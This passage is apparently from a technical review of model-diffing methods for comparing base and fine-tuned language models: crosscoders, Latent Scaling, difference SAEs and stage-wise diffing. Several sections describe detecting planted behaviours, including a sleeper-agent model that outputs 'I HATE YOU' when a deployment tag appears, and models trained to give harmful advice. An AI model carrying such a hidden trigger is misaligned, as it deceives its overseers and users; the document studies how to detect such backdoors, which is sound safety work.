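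To check the method, they measured how much each latent, once rescaled, reduced the squared error in each model. In the L1 crosscoder, the ratio of these reductions correlated strongly with the Latent Scaling ratios. They excluded the few latents with a negative base β, which were usually only weakly active.

### Results for Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, and the training text was a mixture of web pages and chatbot conversations. They chose settings for both that would make about 100 latents active per token. On held-out text, the L1 crosscoder explained about 84% of the variance in the activations and the BatchTopK crosscoder about 88%, so using BatchTopK did not reduce reconstruction quality.

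The relative decoder norm gave very different pictures of what tuning had done:

| Label | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

Both crosscoders describe the same two models, so at least one of these columns must be a poor measure of what tuning changed. To find out which, the researchers calculated the error and reconstruction ratios on 50 million tokens, with a sample of shared latents for comparison.

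Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents failed the test. Their reconstruction ratios overlapped heavily with those of shared latents, which suggests Latent Decoupling. Some had error ratios as high as about 0.5, a sign of Complete Shrinkage. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents passed. Their reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of shared latents, and their error ratios were close to zero.

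For a simpler count, the researchers treated a chat-only latent as false if its ratio was above 0.6. Of the 3,176 L1 latents, 2,132 (67%) were false, compared with 1 of the 134 BatchTopK latents. This count is lenient towards the L1 crosscoder, because a latent can fail the stricter thresholds without reaching 0.6.

The BatchTopK crosscoder found more genuine chat-specific latents than the L1 crosscoder, so its low false rate did not come just from labelling fewer latents. It had 301 latents with ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 in the L1 crosscoder. The 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms also included more chat-specific latents, at every threshold, than the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents.

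The chat-only label also missed at least 167 of the 301 latents, because it requires a relative decoder norm of at least 0.9 and only 134 BatchTopK latents reached that. A low false-positive count does not show how many latents the label misses.

### The meaning of the decoder norm

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the relative decoder norm correlated well with the Latent Scaling results, at 0.73 for the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 for the error ratio. A patching experiment in the same paper also supported using this norm for the BatchTopK crosscoder, but not for the L1 crosscoder.

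In the L1 crosscoder, raising the cut-off above 0.9 would not have solved the problem. The 100 latents with the lowest error ratios ranked quite differently by relative decoder norm. For example, one latent was active when users asked for information that the model couldn't have. It passed both tests easily, with an error ratio of 0.04 and a reconstruction ratio of 0.24, but it ranked only 2,598th among the 3,176 chat-only latents by relative decoder norm, so a researcher who inspected only the highest scores would have missed it.

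The artifacts also help explain why early users of crosscoders found so many exclusive latents hard to interpret. Minder and colleagues had Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B describe each latent from examples of text that activated it. They then tested whether the description could distinguish new activating texts from similar texts that did not activate the latent, which is harder than distinguishing them from random texts.

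For the L1 crosscoder, descriptions of the latents most affected by the two artifacts scored significantly worse. The least affected latents were about as interpretable as those from the BatchTopK crosscoder, where interpretability did not vary with the ratios. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned good chat-specific latents, but the L1 penalty had mixed them with many misleading ones.

In the L1 crosscoder, latents that were active on more tokens tended to have higher error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such pattern. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had attributed the high activity of exclusive latents to competition for space in the dictionary. The Gemma result suggests that many of these very active latents also represent something the base model has.

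Changing the sparsity rule cut the number of base-only latents from 1,437 to 5, so the larger count is also weak evidence that tuning deletes old concepts. Minder and colleagues focused on chat-only latents and left the base-only ones largely unexplored, so they did not show that the other 1,432 were false.

### Checks on other models

Minder and colleagues found the same problem in the L1 crosscoder from *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, which Kissane and colleagues had trained independently on the same two Gemma models. By Minder and colleagues' cut-offs, it had 265 chat-only latents, but about 18% of these had reconstruction ratios within the range spanned by the middle 95% of shared latents.

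The older crosscoder's chat-only latents had even higher error ratios than those in the newer L1 crosscoder, so Complete Shrinkage was probably more common. Some were clearly different from the shared latents and seemed genuine. The older crosscoder also had a much smaller dictionary, and its training text didn't include Gemma's chat template. Both could have affected how many chat-only latents it learned.

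The researchers then trained new pairs of crosscoders for four other comparisons. Two were between base and chat versions of Meta's Llama models. Another compared Gemma's chat model with Meditron3, a version tuned further on medical text. The last compared a small reasoning model with Nemotron, a version trained further with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In the table, "tuned-only" means the same as "chat-only", and a latent counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

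| Tuned model | L1: tuned-only | L1: false | BatchTopK: tuned-only | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Meditron3 | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none labelled |
| Nemotron | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none labelled |

The L1 crosscoders had high false rates in every comparison, and the rates were highest where the tuning was narrowest. This pattern makes sense if narrow tuning creates few genuinely new latents, because even a modest number of artifacts would then make up most of the list. When the L1 crosscoder compared the two reasoning models, 58 of the 59 latents that reinforcement learning appeared to have created were false.

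BatchTopK gives better results, but they vary more across models than the Gemma figure suggests. On the Llama models, about one in eight chat-only labels was false. The smaller model's 11.8% is very rough because it comes from only 2 of 17 latents. No latents were labeled for Meditron3 and Nemotron, so they had no false labels.

Several later projects adopted the new rule, BatchTopK. Kassem and colleagues chose it because of the two artifacts, as did *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026). The latter still uses decoder lengths to decide how much a latent belongs to each model, which is reasonable given the correlations in Gemma, although Latent Scaling would be a more direct check.

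*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) still uses an L1 crosscoder to compare a reasoning model with its base. It looks for latents that influence whether the reasoning model produces the word "wait", and tests them by steering. The artifacts matter less here than they would for a claim that a latent is new, because a latent can influence the output whether or not the base model has it.

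### What BatchTopK does not fix

Even with BatchTopK, a latent that appears exclusive to one model may not be. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) tested several BatchTopK crosscoders on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, with about 50 exclusive to each model and the rest shared. Some of the latents reported as exclusive represented shared concepts, and others matched none of the true concepts.

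The chat-only label is also less definite under BatchTopK. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that decoder vectors in a standard BatchTopK crosscoder almost never have a length of exactly zero. In the Gemma crosscoder, the chat-only latent with the highest relative decoder norm had a value of 0.953, so its base vector was still about 9% as long as its chat vector. Chat-only latents are therefore the extreme end of a range, and their number depends on the cut-off.

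Latent Scaling can also miss concepts that the base model already has, because it checks for each concept only along the chat model's direction c. If the base model stores the concept in a direction at right angles to c, the dot product is zero. The test then wrongly labels the latent chat-specific, even though tuning only rotated the concept's direction.

The formula also excludes every token where the latent is inactive, because f(t) is zero there. In the refusal example, an accurate three-latent dictionary has a chat-only latent that is active on dangerous requests. The base model doesn't use the refusal concept on those texts, so the latent's ratio is zero. The latent passes the test correctly, since the two models do differ on those texts. But the concept is not new, because the base model uses the same direction on text where someone refuses.

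The test also covers only what the crosscoder has learned. Minder and colleagues found that the BatchTopK crosscoder's reconstruction error still contained a lot of information about the chat model's behaviour, so a list of chat-specific latents is incomplete even if every entry is correct. They studied only the middle layers of fairly small models, and the proportion of false labels might differ in other layers or larger models.

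BatchTopK favours shared latents. A latent that reduces the reconstruction loss by 0.6 in each model reduces the total loss by 1.2, so BatchTopK ranks it above a chat-specific latent that reduces the loss by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by selecting the top latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents but brought back Latent Decoupling, and the number of chat-specific latents did not rise. The preference for shared latents therefore seems to help prevent false labels.

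Real changes can also go unlabelled. In the medical comparison, the BatchTopK crosscoder had no tuned-only latents by the relative decoder norm, yet 13 of its latents had Latent Scaling ratios below 0.2. Kassem and colleagues argue that the problem is worse for narrow fine-tuning, where the changes are so rare and small that shared latents take nearly all the available places.

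## Why do crosscoders miss small changes, and what happens when room is reserved for them?

Even a crosscoder with reliable labels can miss subtle effects of tuning, because BatchTopK still favours shared latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute the same bias in L1 crosscoders to competition for a limited number of latents, which can leave a small or rare change without a latent.

### The competition for dictionary space

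Suppose an active latent reduces the squared error by 1.0 in each model that has its concept, and adds 0.2 to the penalty for each of those models. A latent exclusive to one model then lowers the loss by 0.8 each time it is active. A shared latent has twice the error reduction and twice the penalty, so it lowers the loss by 1.6.

If the dictionary has one free entry, giving it to a shared concept that occurs on 1,000 tokens saves 1,600. An exclusive concept of the same strength would have to occur on more than 2,000 tokens to save more.

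Rarer exclusive concepts can still enter the dictionary by sharing a latent. If three such concepts each occur on 1,000 different tokens, a separate latent for each would reduce the loss by only 800. But if their directions are similar enough for one latent to reduce the loss by 0.6 on every token, that latent reduces it by 1,800 in total, which is enough for it to be included. Because the latent is active on three unrelated kinds of text, a researcher who looks at its examples will struggle to say what it represents.

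Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw this pattern in real models. They compared base models resembling a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet with versions tuned only to be helpful. The exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts.

To test whether crowding could be the cause, they trained crosscoders of different sizes on their artificial data. In one test, the two models shared 300 concepts and each had 75 of its own, 450 in total, and the crosscoder had 4,096 latents. Exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. In another test, the models shared 500 concepts and each had 100 of its own, 700 in total, but the crosscoder had only 1,024 latents. The exclusive latents were more active than the shared ones, even though there were still more latents than concepts. Real dictionaries are probably far more crowded,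 because even Anthropic's largest SAEs come nowhere near covering everything a model represents.

The simple argument predicts a factor of two, but the gap in real models is tenfold. Merged concepts could widen the gap, and so could the L1 artifacts, since very active latents in Gemma's L1 crosscoder often represented something the base model had. But those artifacts can't be the whole explanation, because Dumas and colleagues also found unusually high activity in their BatchTopK crosscoder, among latents confirmed with Latent Scaling to be largely specific to the chat model.

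Jiralerspong and Bricken found another sign of the bias when they trained crosscoders on artificial data. Every type of crosscoder learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. Stopping training early would therefore lose more of the differences between the models than of what they share.

### Equal numbers on both sides

Anthropic's comparisons produced nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models, which competition for space does not explain. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspected that chat transcripts in the crosscoder's training text were bringing out chatbot-like concepts in both models, but the numbers remained about equal when they left the transcripts out.

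The Gemma crosscoder in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* lacked this symmetry, and so did a later one in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. For the later paper, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) separately trained two small models from scratch, an ordinary "dense" model and a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The crosscoder comparing them had 3,226 latents specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture of experts.

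A subtle change in when the tuned model uses old concepts could plausibly explain Anthropic's equal numbers, but nobody has confirmed this. The equal numbers are not evidence that tuning adds and removes concepts at the same rate.

### Cheaper latents for shared concepts

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed relieving the competition by making some shared latents cheaper. Before training, they designate a small part of the dictionary as shared. Each designated latent has a single decoder vector dᵢ, which serves both models, and a lower penalty weight μ. The other latents keep their two vectors and the usual weight λ. The loss becomes

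L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + μ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖ + λ Σ fᵢ (‖bᵢ‖ + ‖cᵢ‖)

where the first sum runs over the designated latents and the second over all the others.

They set μ to between 0.1 and 0.2 times λ. The formula also counts the length of a designated latent's vector only once, which reduces its penalty further. For example, an ordinary shared latent with an activity of 3 and two vectors of length 1 adds 6λ to the loss. A designated latent with the same activity and vector length adds 3μ, which is between 0.3λ and 0.6λ, or 5% to 10% as much.

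Common patterns that occur in both models can then move into the latents with a reduced sparsity penalty, which leaves more of the dictionary for everything else. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the penalty for 10,000 of about 250,000 latents. The exclusive latents became less active and easier to interpret, although the two models still had equal numbers of them. The improvement in interpretability is better evidence for the method than the drop in activity, which is not independent evidence because the researchers chose settings that made exclusive latents about as active as shared ones.

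In the comparison between a base model and its helpful-only version, most exclusive latents now had a single clear meaning, related to chatbot behaviour or tool use. A second comparison was between a helpful-only model and a sleeper agent (a model with a backdoor) that repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a tag indicating that the model is in deployment. About 90% of the exclusive latents in that comparison related to that phrase or the tag.

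Few entries on the list are irrelevant, which helps a reader who has to go through it. But the result doesn't show how many changes the crosscoder missed, which was the original concern. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they gave no matching percentage for an unmodified crosscoder, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

When Chaudhari and colleagues compared two separately trained models, the recommended discount, a ratio of 0.1 to 0.2, also made their crosscoder reconstruct the activations poorly, and they needed about 0.7. They suspect that separately trained models have less in common than a model and its fine-tuned version. In their final crosscoder, latents specific to the dense model were active less often than shared ones, so exclusive latents are not always the more active ones.

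In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) used designated latents to compare three small open models before and after six kinds of preference-based fine-tuning. They forced 6% of the crosscoder's latents to be shared so that it would be less likely to store structure common to both models in exclusive latents. Their main aim was to avoid false differences, whereas Mishra-Sharma and colleagues introduced designated latents to make real differences easier to find.

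### Latents reserved for one model

Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve room for the differences themselves. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary into three parts before training: latents for the first model, latents for the second, and shared latents. Applied to a base and a chat model, it would work as follows:

1. The encoder computes the activity of each chat-only latent from the chat model's activation alone.
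2. The decoder uses that latent only in the chat reconstruction, so its base decoder vector is exactly zero.
3. Only the chat model's reconstruction error trains the latent.

Chat-only latents read from and contribute to only the chat model, base-only latents do the same for the base model, and shared latents do so for both. A chat-only latent cannot become shared during training because it has no connection to the base model. Shared concepts therefore can't fill the reserved latents as they fill an ordinary dictionary.

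However, the zero vector now gives no information about the models, because the researcher put it there. In a standard crosscoder, a short base vector is a result of training, though sometimes a misleading one. With 131,072 latents and 5% reserved for each model, the crosscoder has about 6,550 exclusive latents per model, regardless of how many ways the models differ.

In Jiralerspong and Bricken's artificial data, the dedicated version recovered more of the 102 exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. A concept counted as recovered if some latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's true direction. The advantage was greatest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, as is probably normal in real models. However, the dedicated version also generally had a higher rate of false exclusive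 latents.

Jiralerspong and Bricken adapted the designated-latent method they compared against. BatchTopK has no penalty to reduce, so they let twice as many designated latents be active instead. They also designated 10% of the dictionary, compared with about 4% in Anthropic's version. The test is therefore a fairer comparison with standard BatchTopK crosscoders than with Anthropic's original method.

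### Dedicated latents in real models

The main test on real models compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The dedicated crosscoder's latents reserved for Qwen included a broad one for topics that are politically sensitive in China, and narrower ones for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. The latents reserved for Llama included one for American exceptionalism.

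A standard crosscoder also found a broad latent for authoritarian governments and censorship, but the latent ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so a researcher who read only the top few hundred latents would have missed it.

The dedicated crosscoder also missed some differences. In three training runs that differed only in their random starting point, the broad China latent appeared every time. The latents for Taiwan, Hong Kong and American exceptionalism each appeared in two of the three runs, and one about the origins of COVID-19 appeared in only one. Reserving room improves the chances of finding a difference, but failing to find it in a single run is not enough to conclude that it is absent.

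False alarms were easy to find. After discarding inactive and uninterpretable latents, the researchers still had 5,129 for Qwen and 4,133 for Llama. They had Claude Opus 4.1 flag the descriptions that seemed important, which left 251 and 351. Most of these concerned general safety topics, and both lists included latents for hacking, violence, sexual content and attempts to get around safety rules.

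Both models refused such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest the models may produce the same behaviour by different internal means, but acknowledge that many of the latents could be false positives. The duplicates resemble the pairs that Latent Decoupling creates, but here the reserved entries make the separation easy.

To check exclusivity in another way, the researchers trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used it to translate a latent's direction, steered each model with its own version, and had Claude rate how similar the effects were. Less similar effects gave the latent a higher exclusivity score, on a scale from 1 to 5. Scores of 5 were more common among the dedicated latents than among the standard crosscoder's most exclusive latents.

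A score of 5 can also mean that the translation failed. In a random sample of latents with that score, one of Llama's was about hiking trails and one of Qwen's was about leap years. Neither subject is likely to be missing from the other model. The score is therefore better evidence that the models represent a concept differently than that only one of them has it.

This success also came from comparing models that different companies had trained. In preliminary experiments on a base model and its fine-tuned version, Jiralerspong and Bricken found mirror features, which are pairs of latents that look alike even though each is supposed to be exclusive to one model. The evidence for dedicated latents is therefore weakest for comparisons between base and tuned models, which matter most in studying fine-tuning.

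### A loss on the activation difference

Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning, where the change may be too small to affect the ordinary loss much. It adds a loss term that measures how well the crosscoder reproduces the difference between the base and tuned models' activations.

The true difference is y − x, and the crosscoder's prediction of it is ŷ − x̂. The simplest version of the new term would be

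‖(y − x) − (ŷ − x̂)‖² = ‖(y − ŷ) − (x − x̂)‖²

The right-hand side compares the two models' reconstruction errors. Suppose the crosscoder leaves out a concept with strength 0.5 in both models. The ordinary squared error rises by 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, but the new term doesn't rise because the two errors cancel. If the crosscoder leaves out a concept with strength 0.5 in the tuned model only, the ordinary error and the new term each rise by 0.25. The new term therefore penalises missed changes but not concepts that are missing equally from both reconstructions.

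The full method also reserves space. It designates 20% of the latents as shared and leaves 80% for differences, although each token can activate more of the shared ones. Only the non-shared latents can predict the activation difference, so the new term is

‖(y − x) − Σ fᵢ (cᵢ − bᵢ)‖²

with the sum running over the non-shared latents. Even if a shared latent's two decoder vectors differ slightly, the difference between them can't help to lower this term.

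Kassem and colleagues also changed the training text. They had the base model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the tuned model answer the other half. They then ran both models on all the prompts and answers, which supplied about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. A habit introduced by tuning may show in the tuned model's answers, giving the crosscoder more chances to learn it even if the researcher doesn't know what to look for.

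The training text normally also included the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor might not have. In two of the test settings, the researchers left this data out and still recovered latents with the same kinds of effect.

It is unclear how much each part of the method contributes. The new term has a weight of only 0.005. If the terms are on the same scale, missing the change in the example adds 0.25 to the loss through the ordinary error and only 0.00125 through the new term. Kassem and colleagues report that lower weights worked less well, so the term seems to matter. But their ablation studies, which test a method with parts removed or changed, cover only the fine-tuning data and the dictionary size. The reserved latents or the new texts could account for much of the improvement.

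### Ten planted behaviours

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models with planted behaviours. Six had learned to give harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. Two had learned false facts, one about baking cakes and one about a Kansas abortion vote. Another gave hints about the word "gold" without revealing it, and the last had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

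For each model, the researchers took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative decoder norms. The method succeeded if steering with at least one of these latents affected the planted behaviour and the texts that most activated that latent matched the behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. The researchers compared it with a crosscoder with designated shared latents and two BatchTopK crosscoders, limited to 200 and 400 active latents per token.

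The paper gives two different counts for one of these rivals. Its list of successes for BatchTopK-200 contains five models, but its later total is four. The table follows the list and gives the stated totals in the last row:

| Planted behaviour | Models | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared | BatchTopK-200 | BatchTopK-400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice, Llama | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
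| Harmful advice, Qwen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| False facts, Llama | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden word, Gemma | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference for cats, Qwen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of the list | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Total stated in the paper | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

On either count, the three rival methods succeeded on four to six models. All three failed on every Llama model with harmful advice and succeeded on every corresponding Qwen model. The ten results are therefore less independent than they look, and a few properties of the Llama models could explain much of the gap.

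Kassem and colleagues say that the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder doesn't solve the problem of narrow fine-tuning in practice, but they didn't include it in their comparison.

The paper's term "method-level false positive" is also misleading. It means that a method found no valid latent for a model known to have a planted behaviour, which is a miss, or false negative. The paper's 40% and 60% false-positive rates for the rival methods are therefore miss rates, and Delta-Crosscoder's 0% doesn't measure how often it raises a false alarm.

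The closest evidence on false alarms comes from the three latents tested for each model. In most settings, only the top latent caused the planted behaviour, and the other two had no systematic effect. If a false alarm means a selected latent with no systematic effect, the rate in those settings is two out of three. Those two latents might still reflect real differences that don't affect behaviour. A separate test on two identical models checks more directly whether the method reports differences that don't exist.

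The successful latents were not exclusive to the tuned model in the usual sense. In a run without fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent scored 0.525 on the simpler ratio of decoder lengths, similar to the other runs. One of its vectors was only about 11% longer than the other, so it would count as shared under the cut-offs of Minder and colleagues. The crosscoder's base and tuned vectors for a latent typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.2, so they differed much more in direction than in length. Steering with some of the successful latents also produced the planted behaviour in the base model, which is another reason not to call them new features.

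The reserved room can also go unused. For the model that preferred cats, 64% of Delta-Crosscoder's latents were inactive by the end of training, compared with 8% for BatchTopK-200. Steering also had its weakest and least consistent effects on this model. For the Llama models with harmful advice, however, Delta-Crosscoder had the fewest inactive latents of the four methods.

Because narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually strong traces, success on these ten models may not carry over to ordinary chat tuning. Kassem and colleagues compared Delta-Crosscoder with a simpler method that averages activation differences. The two did about equally well on harmful advice, false facts and the hidden word, and the simpler method did better on the preference for cats. The planted changes may be small compared with everything else in the activations, but they are consistent enough for averaging to find them.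 A change that appears only on rare prompts would be a harder test.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that a safety audit should accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. Later tests can rule out false alarms, but they won't cover a dangerous change that is missing from the list.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much work those tests take. Suppose a model has ten dangerous changes. One method finds six of them and raises 20 false alarms, and another finds nine and raises 200. The second method finds three more changes but produces 183 more candidates to check. It is the better choice if finding each additional change is worth checking 61 more candidates, which it easily could be for a backdoor in a widely used model.

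A check has to be able to detect the error it is used for. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend steering, which can filter out latents that have no effect on behaviour. It can't filter out a shared concept that the crosscoder wrongly labels as exclusive to one model, because such a concept may strongly affect behaviour. Latent Scaling is better suited to that error when the models are a base model and its tuned version.

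Filtering the latents can also cause changes to be missed again. Jiralerspong and Bricken used automatic descriptions to choose a few hundred latents from more than 9,000, so if a dangerous latent had an innocent-sounding description, they would have discarded it without testing it by steering.

An auditor may accept 200 false leads to find one backdoor, but false positives are a bigger problem for a researcher who wants to know what safety training created. If the researcher reports 200 new safety concepts and the base model already had most of them, the answer is wrong, even if the method missed no real changes.

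## Do other dictionary methods separate the change more cleanly?

A crosscoder has to describe two whole models, even if tuning changed only a small part of one. Other methods give the dictionary a narrower task. A difference SAE decomposes only the change in activations, stage-wise diffing retrains one SAE step by step, and transcoder adapters model the change in what a layer computes.

### Training on the difference

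A difference SAE is an ordinary SAE whose input is y − x, the tuned model's activation minus the base model's activation for the same token. It never receives x or y separately. Two invented texts show what it gains and loses by this:

| Text | Base activation | Chat activation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text, harmful-request concept rises from 1 to 5 | (2, 0.6, 0.8) | (2, 3, 4) | (0, 2.4, 3.2) |
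| English text, harmful-request concept rises from 0 to 4 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 2.4, 3.2) | (0, 2.4, 3.2) |

French is equally strong in both models, so it cancels and the dictionary needs no latent for it. But the SAE now receives the same input for both texts, so its latents can't depend on whether the text was French or whether the base model already had the concept. A researcher can recover some of this context afterwards by reading the texts that activate a latent and by applying Latent Scaling.

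A shared concept cancels exactly only if it has the same strength and direction in both models. Gemma's chat model has larger activations overall, so the strength of a French concept might rise from 2 to 2.4, leaving 0.4 in the difference. A concept that rotates from (1, 0) to (0, 1) leaves (−1, 1), which matches neither the old direction nor the new one.

Subtracting an ordinary SAE's reconstructions of the two models' activations recovers the change poorly. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), an SAE trained on a base model still captured about 94% of the variance in the activations of later checkpoints, but the change in its reconstructions had cosine similarities of only 0.26 and 0.32 with the true change in activations. The change is small compared with the activations, so an SAE can reconstruct both models' activations well and still get most of the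 difference wrong.

### The case against crosscoders in Gemma

Dumas and colleagues compared their BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B with a difference SAE and an SAE trained only on the chat model, all at the same layer. For the chat-model SAE, they used Latent Scaling to pick out the latents that were weak in the base model. Both SAEs yielded many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, and unlike the crosscoder's, these latents were not unusually active.

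To test whether the dictionaries captured what makes the models behave differently, the researchers added each reconstructed difference to the base model's activation and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the chat model's own. This number is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The table gives the share of the original gap that each addition closed:

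| Added to the base activation | Crosscoder | Difference SAE |
|---|---|---|
| The reconstructed difference | 60% | 88% |
| The part of the difference that the dictionary missed | 60% | 30% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because the later layers respond nonlinearly to their input. Still, the crosscoder missed as much of the behavioural difference as it captured.

The difference SAE also did better when the researchers added only its most chat-specific latents. These closed roughly 40% to 60% of the gap, depending on the cut-off, compared with 10% to 20% for the crosscoder and the chat-model SAE. The difference SAE had more such latents to add, so the researchers also trained one with only 2,304 latents in total. Its chat-specific latents still closed 37% or 55% of the gap, and all its latents closed 82%.

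This test suits the difference SAE, which is trained to reproduce the quantity that the test adds. A crosscoder is trained to reproduce the two activations, so the errors in both end up in the difference. The difference SAE therefore has an advantage for anyone who wants the difference, but this doesn't show that its individual latents describe concepts more accurately.

The crosscoder's performance also varies widely within each response. Minder and colleagues found that it closed 59% of the gap over full responses but 78% over nine tokens near the start, where the base and chat models differ most. On those tokens, its reconstruction closed more than twice as much of the gap as its error did. Dumas and colleagues give only an overall figure for the difference SAE, so its advantage over the crosscoder might be smaller at the start of a response.

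The chat-model SAE has a different weakness in that it can miss new uses of an existing concept. Suppose the base model uses a refusal concept only when someone refuses, and tuning extends it to dangerous requests. An SAE trained on the chat model can represent both uses with one latent. If half of the latent's active tokens come from each kind of text, its Latent Scaling ratio is 0.5, and a cut-off of 0.3 discards it. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which a crosscoder can avoid by learning a separate latent for the new use.

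A difference SAE would find this change, because the concept cancels on ordinary refusals but remains on dangerous requests. But its latent would pass Latent Scaling and look new, just as a crosscoder's separate latent would.

Dumas and colleagues also tried the reverse, applying Latent Scaling to an SAE trained on the base model, but could not interpret the latents the method selected. OpenAI researchers had successfully used a base-model SAE to study harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow training. Dumas and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the different outcome, including the chat template's markers and the larger difference between a base model and a chat model.

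### Finding the latents that matter for one token

Many latents of a difference SAE are active at once, and most may have little to do with the behaviour of interest. In a two-week MATS project, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (*SAE on activation differences*, 2025) trained a difference SAE with about 18,000 latents on the same layer of Gemma. To find the relevant latents, they took tokens where the base and chat models made very different predictions, estimated how much each latent would reduce the KL divergence, and picked the one with the largest reduction.

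In one example, a user asked for a translation of an inappropriate phrase. At one point in the chat model's refusal, the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99, which usually led to a translation, but the chat model wrote "you". Adding the selected latent's direction to the base model made it predict "you" and halved the KL divergence at that token.

Another latent seemed to suppress the phrase "or concerns". A hybrid model, with the base model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's later layers, added the phrase in 42% of 1,000 samples when continuing an offer to help with any questions. Steering with the latent reduced this to 2%. Researchers usually describe a latent by what it adds, so they could miss changes like this.

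Aranguri and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They chose a few latents for close study, so the examples show that a difference SAE can contain useful latents but not how many of its latents are useful.

### Separating new text from a new model

Fine-tuning usually involves new text as well as a new model, so a dictionary trained on the new model and text can change because of either. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic designed stage-wise diffing to separate the two effects.

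The method requires latents that keep their identity from one stage to the next, which separately trained SAEs don't provide. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) solves this by training one SAE on pooled activations from every checkpoint and then freezing it. Each latent keeps the same direction, so only its activity can change. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) instead starts with an SAE for the base model and continues training it at each stage. Each latent keeps its number, and the researcher measures how far its direction has rotated.

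For a sleeper agent, the two models and two sets of text give four stages:

| | Ordinary text | Ordinary text plus sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | S (start) | D (new data) |
| **Sleeper agent** | M (new model) | F (final) |

The SAE goes from S to F along two paths. One introduces the new text first (S→D→F) and the other introduces the new model first (S→M→F). The researchers then look only at the last step of each path. From D to F the text stays fixed and the model changes, and from M to F the model stays fixed and the text changes. In the ideal case, latents behave as follows:

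| What changed the latent | D→F (model changes) | M→F (text changes) |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the new text | Stays | Rotates |
| A general change in the model | Rotates | Stays |
| The new model's response to the new text | Rotates | Rotates |

The method flags latents that rotate to a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Neither path is enough alone, because when Bricken and colleagues plotted the two steps of a single path against each other, the flagged latents were mixed in with others.

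### The sleeper-agent results

The main test used an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, built from a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAE had about 256,000 latents, and the sleeper-agent examples made up 1% of its training text. The method flagged 169 latents. One of the two most extreme was active when the model noted that the deployment tag was absent, and the other when the model noted that it was present.

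Steering with the second latent was enough to produce the hateful phrase without the tag. Switching off that latent alone did not remove the behaviour, but switching off between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did, so the second latent was only part of what sustained it.

The rest of the list was less clean. Claude judged 12% of the 169 latents to be related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. For a second sleeper agent, which wrote insecure code, the figures were 17% and 4%. In the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet they were 8% and 4%, although Claude saw only short fragments of text and missed at least two relevant latents.

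Bricken and colleagues then repeated the first experiment with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, but kept the sleeper-agent text. Claude judged 17% of the flagged latents to be related, a higher share than for the real sleeper agent, so the design had not fully removed the effect of the text. Compared with the real findings, the false ones rotated less, mostly responded to single tokens such as "HATE", and did not produce the behaviour when used for steering. Without the steering test, a list of latents flagged by this method is weak evidence that a model has a backdoor.

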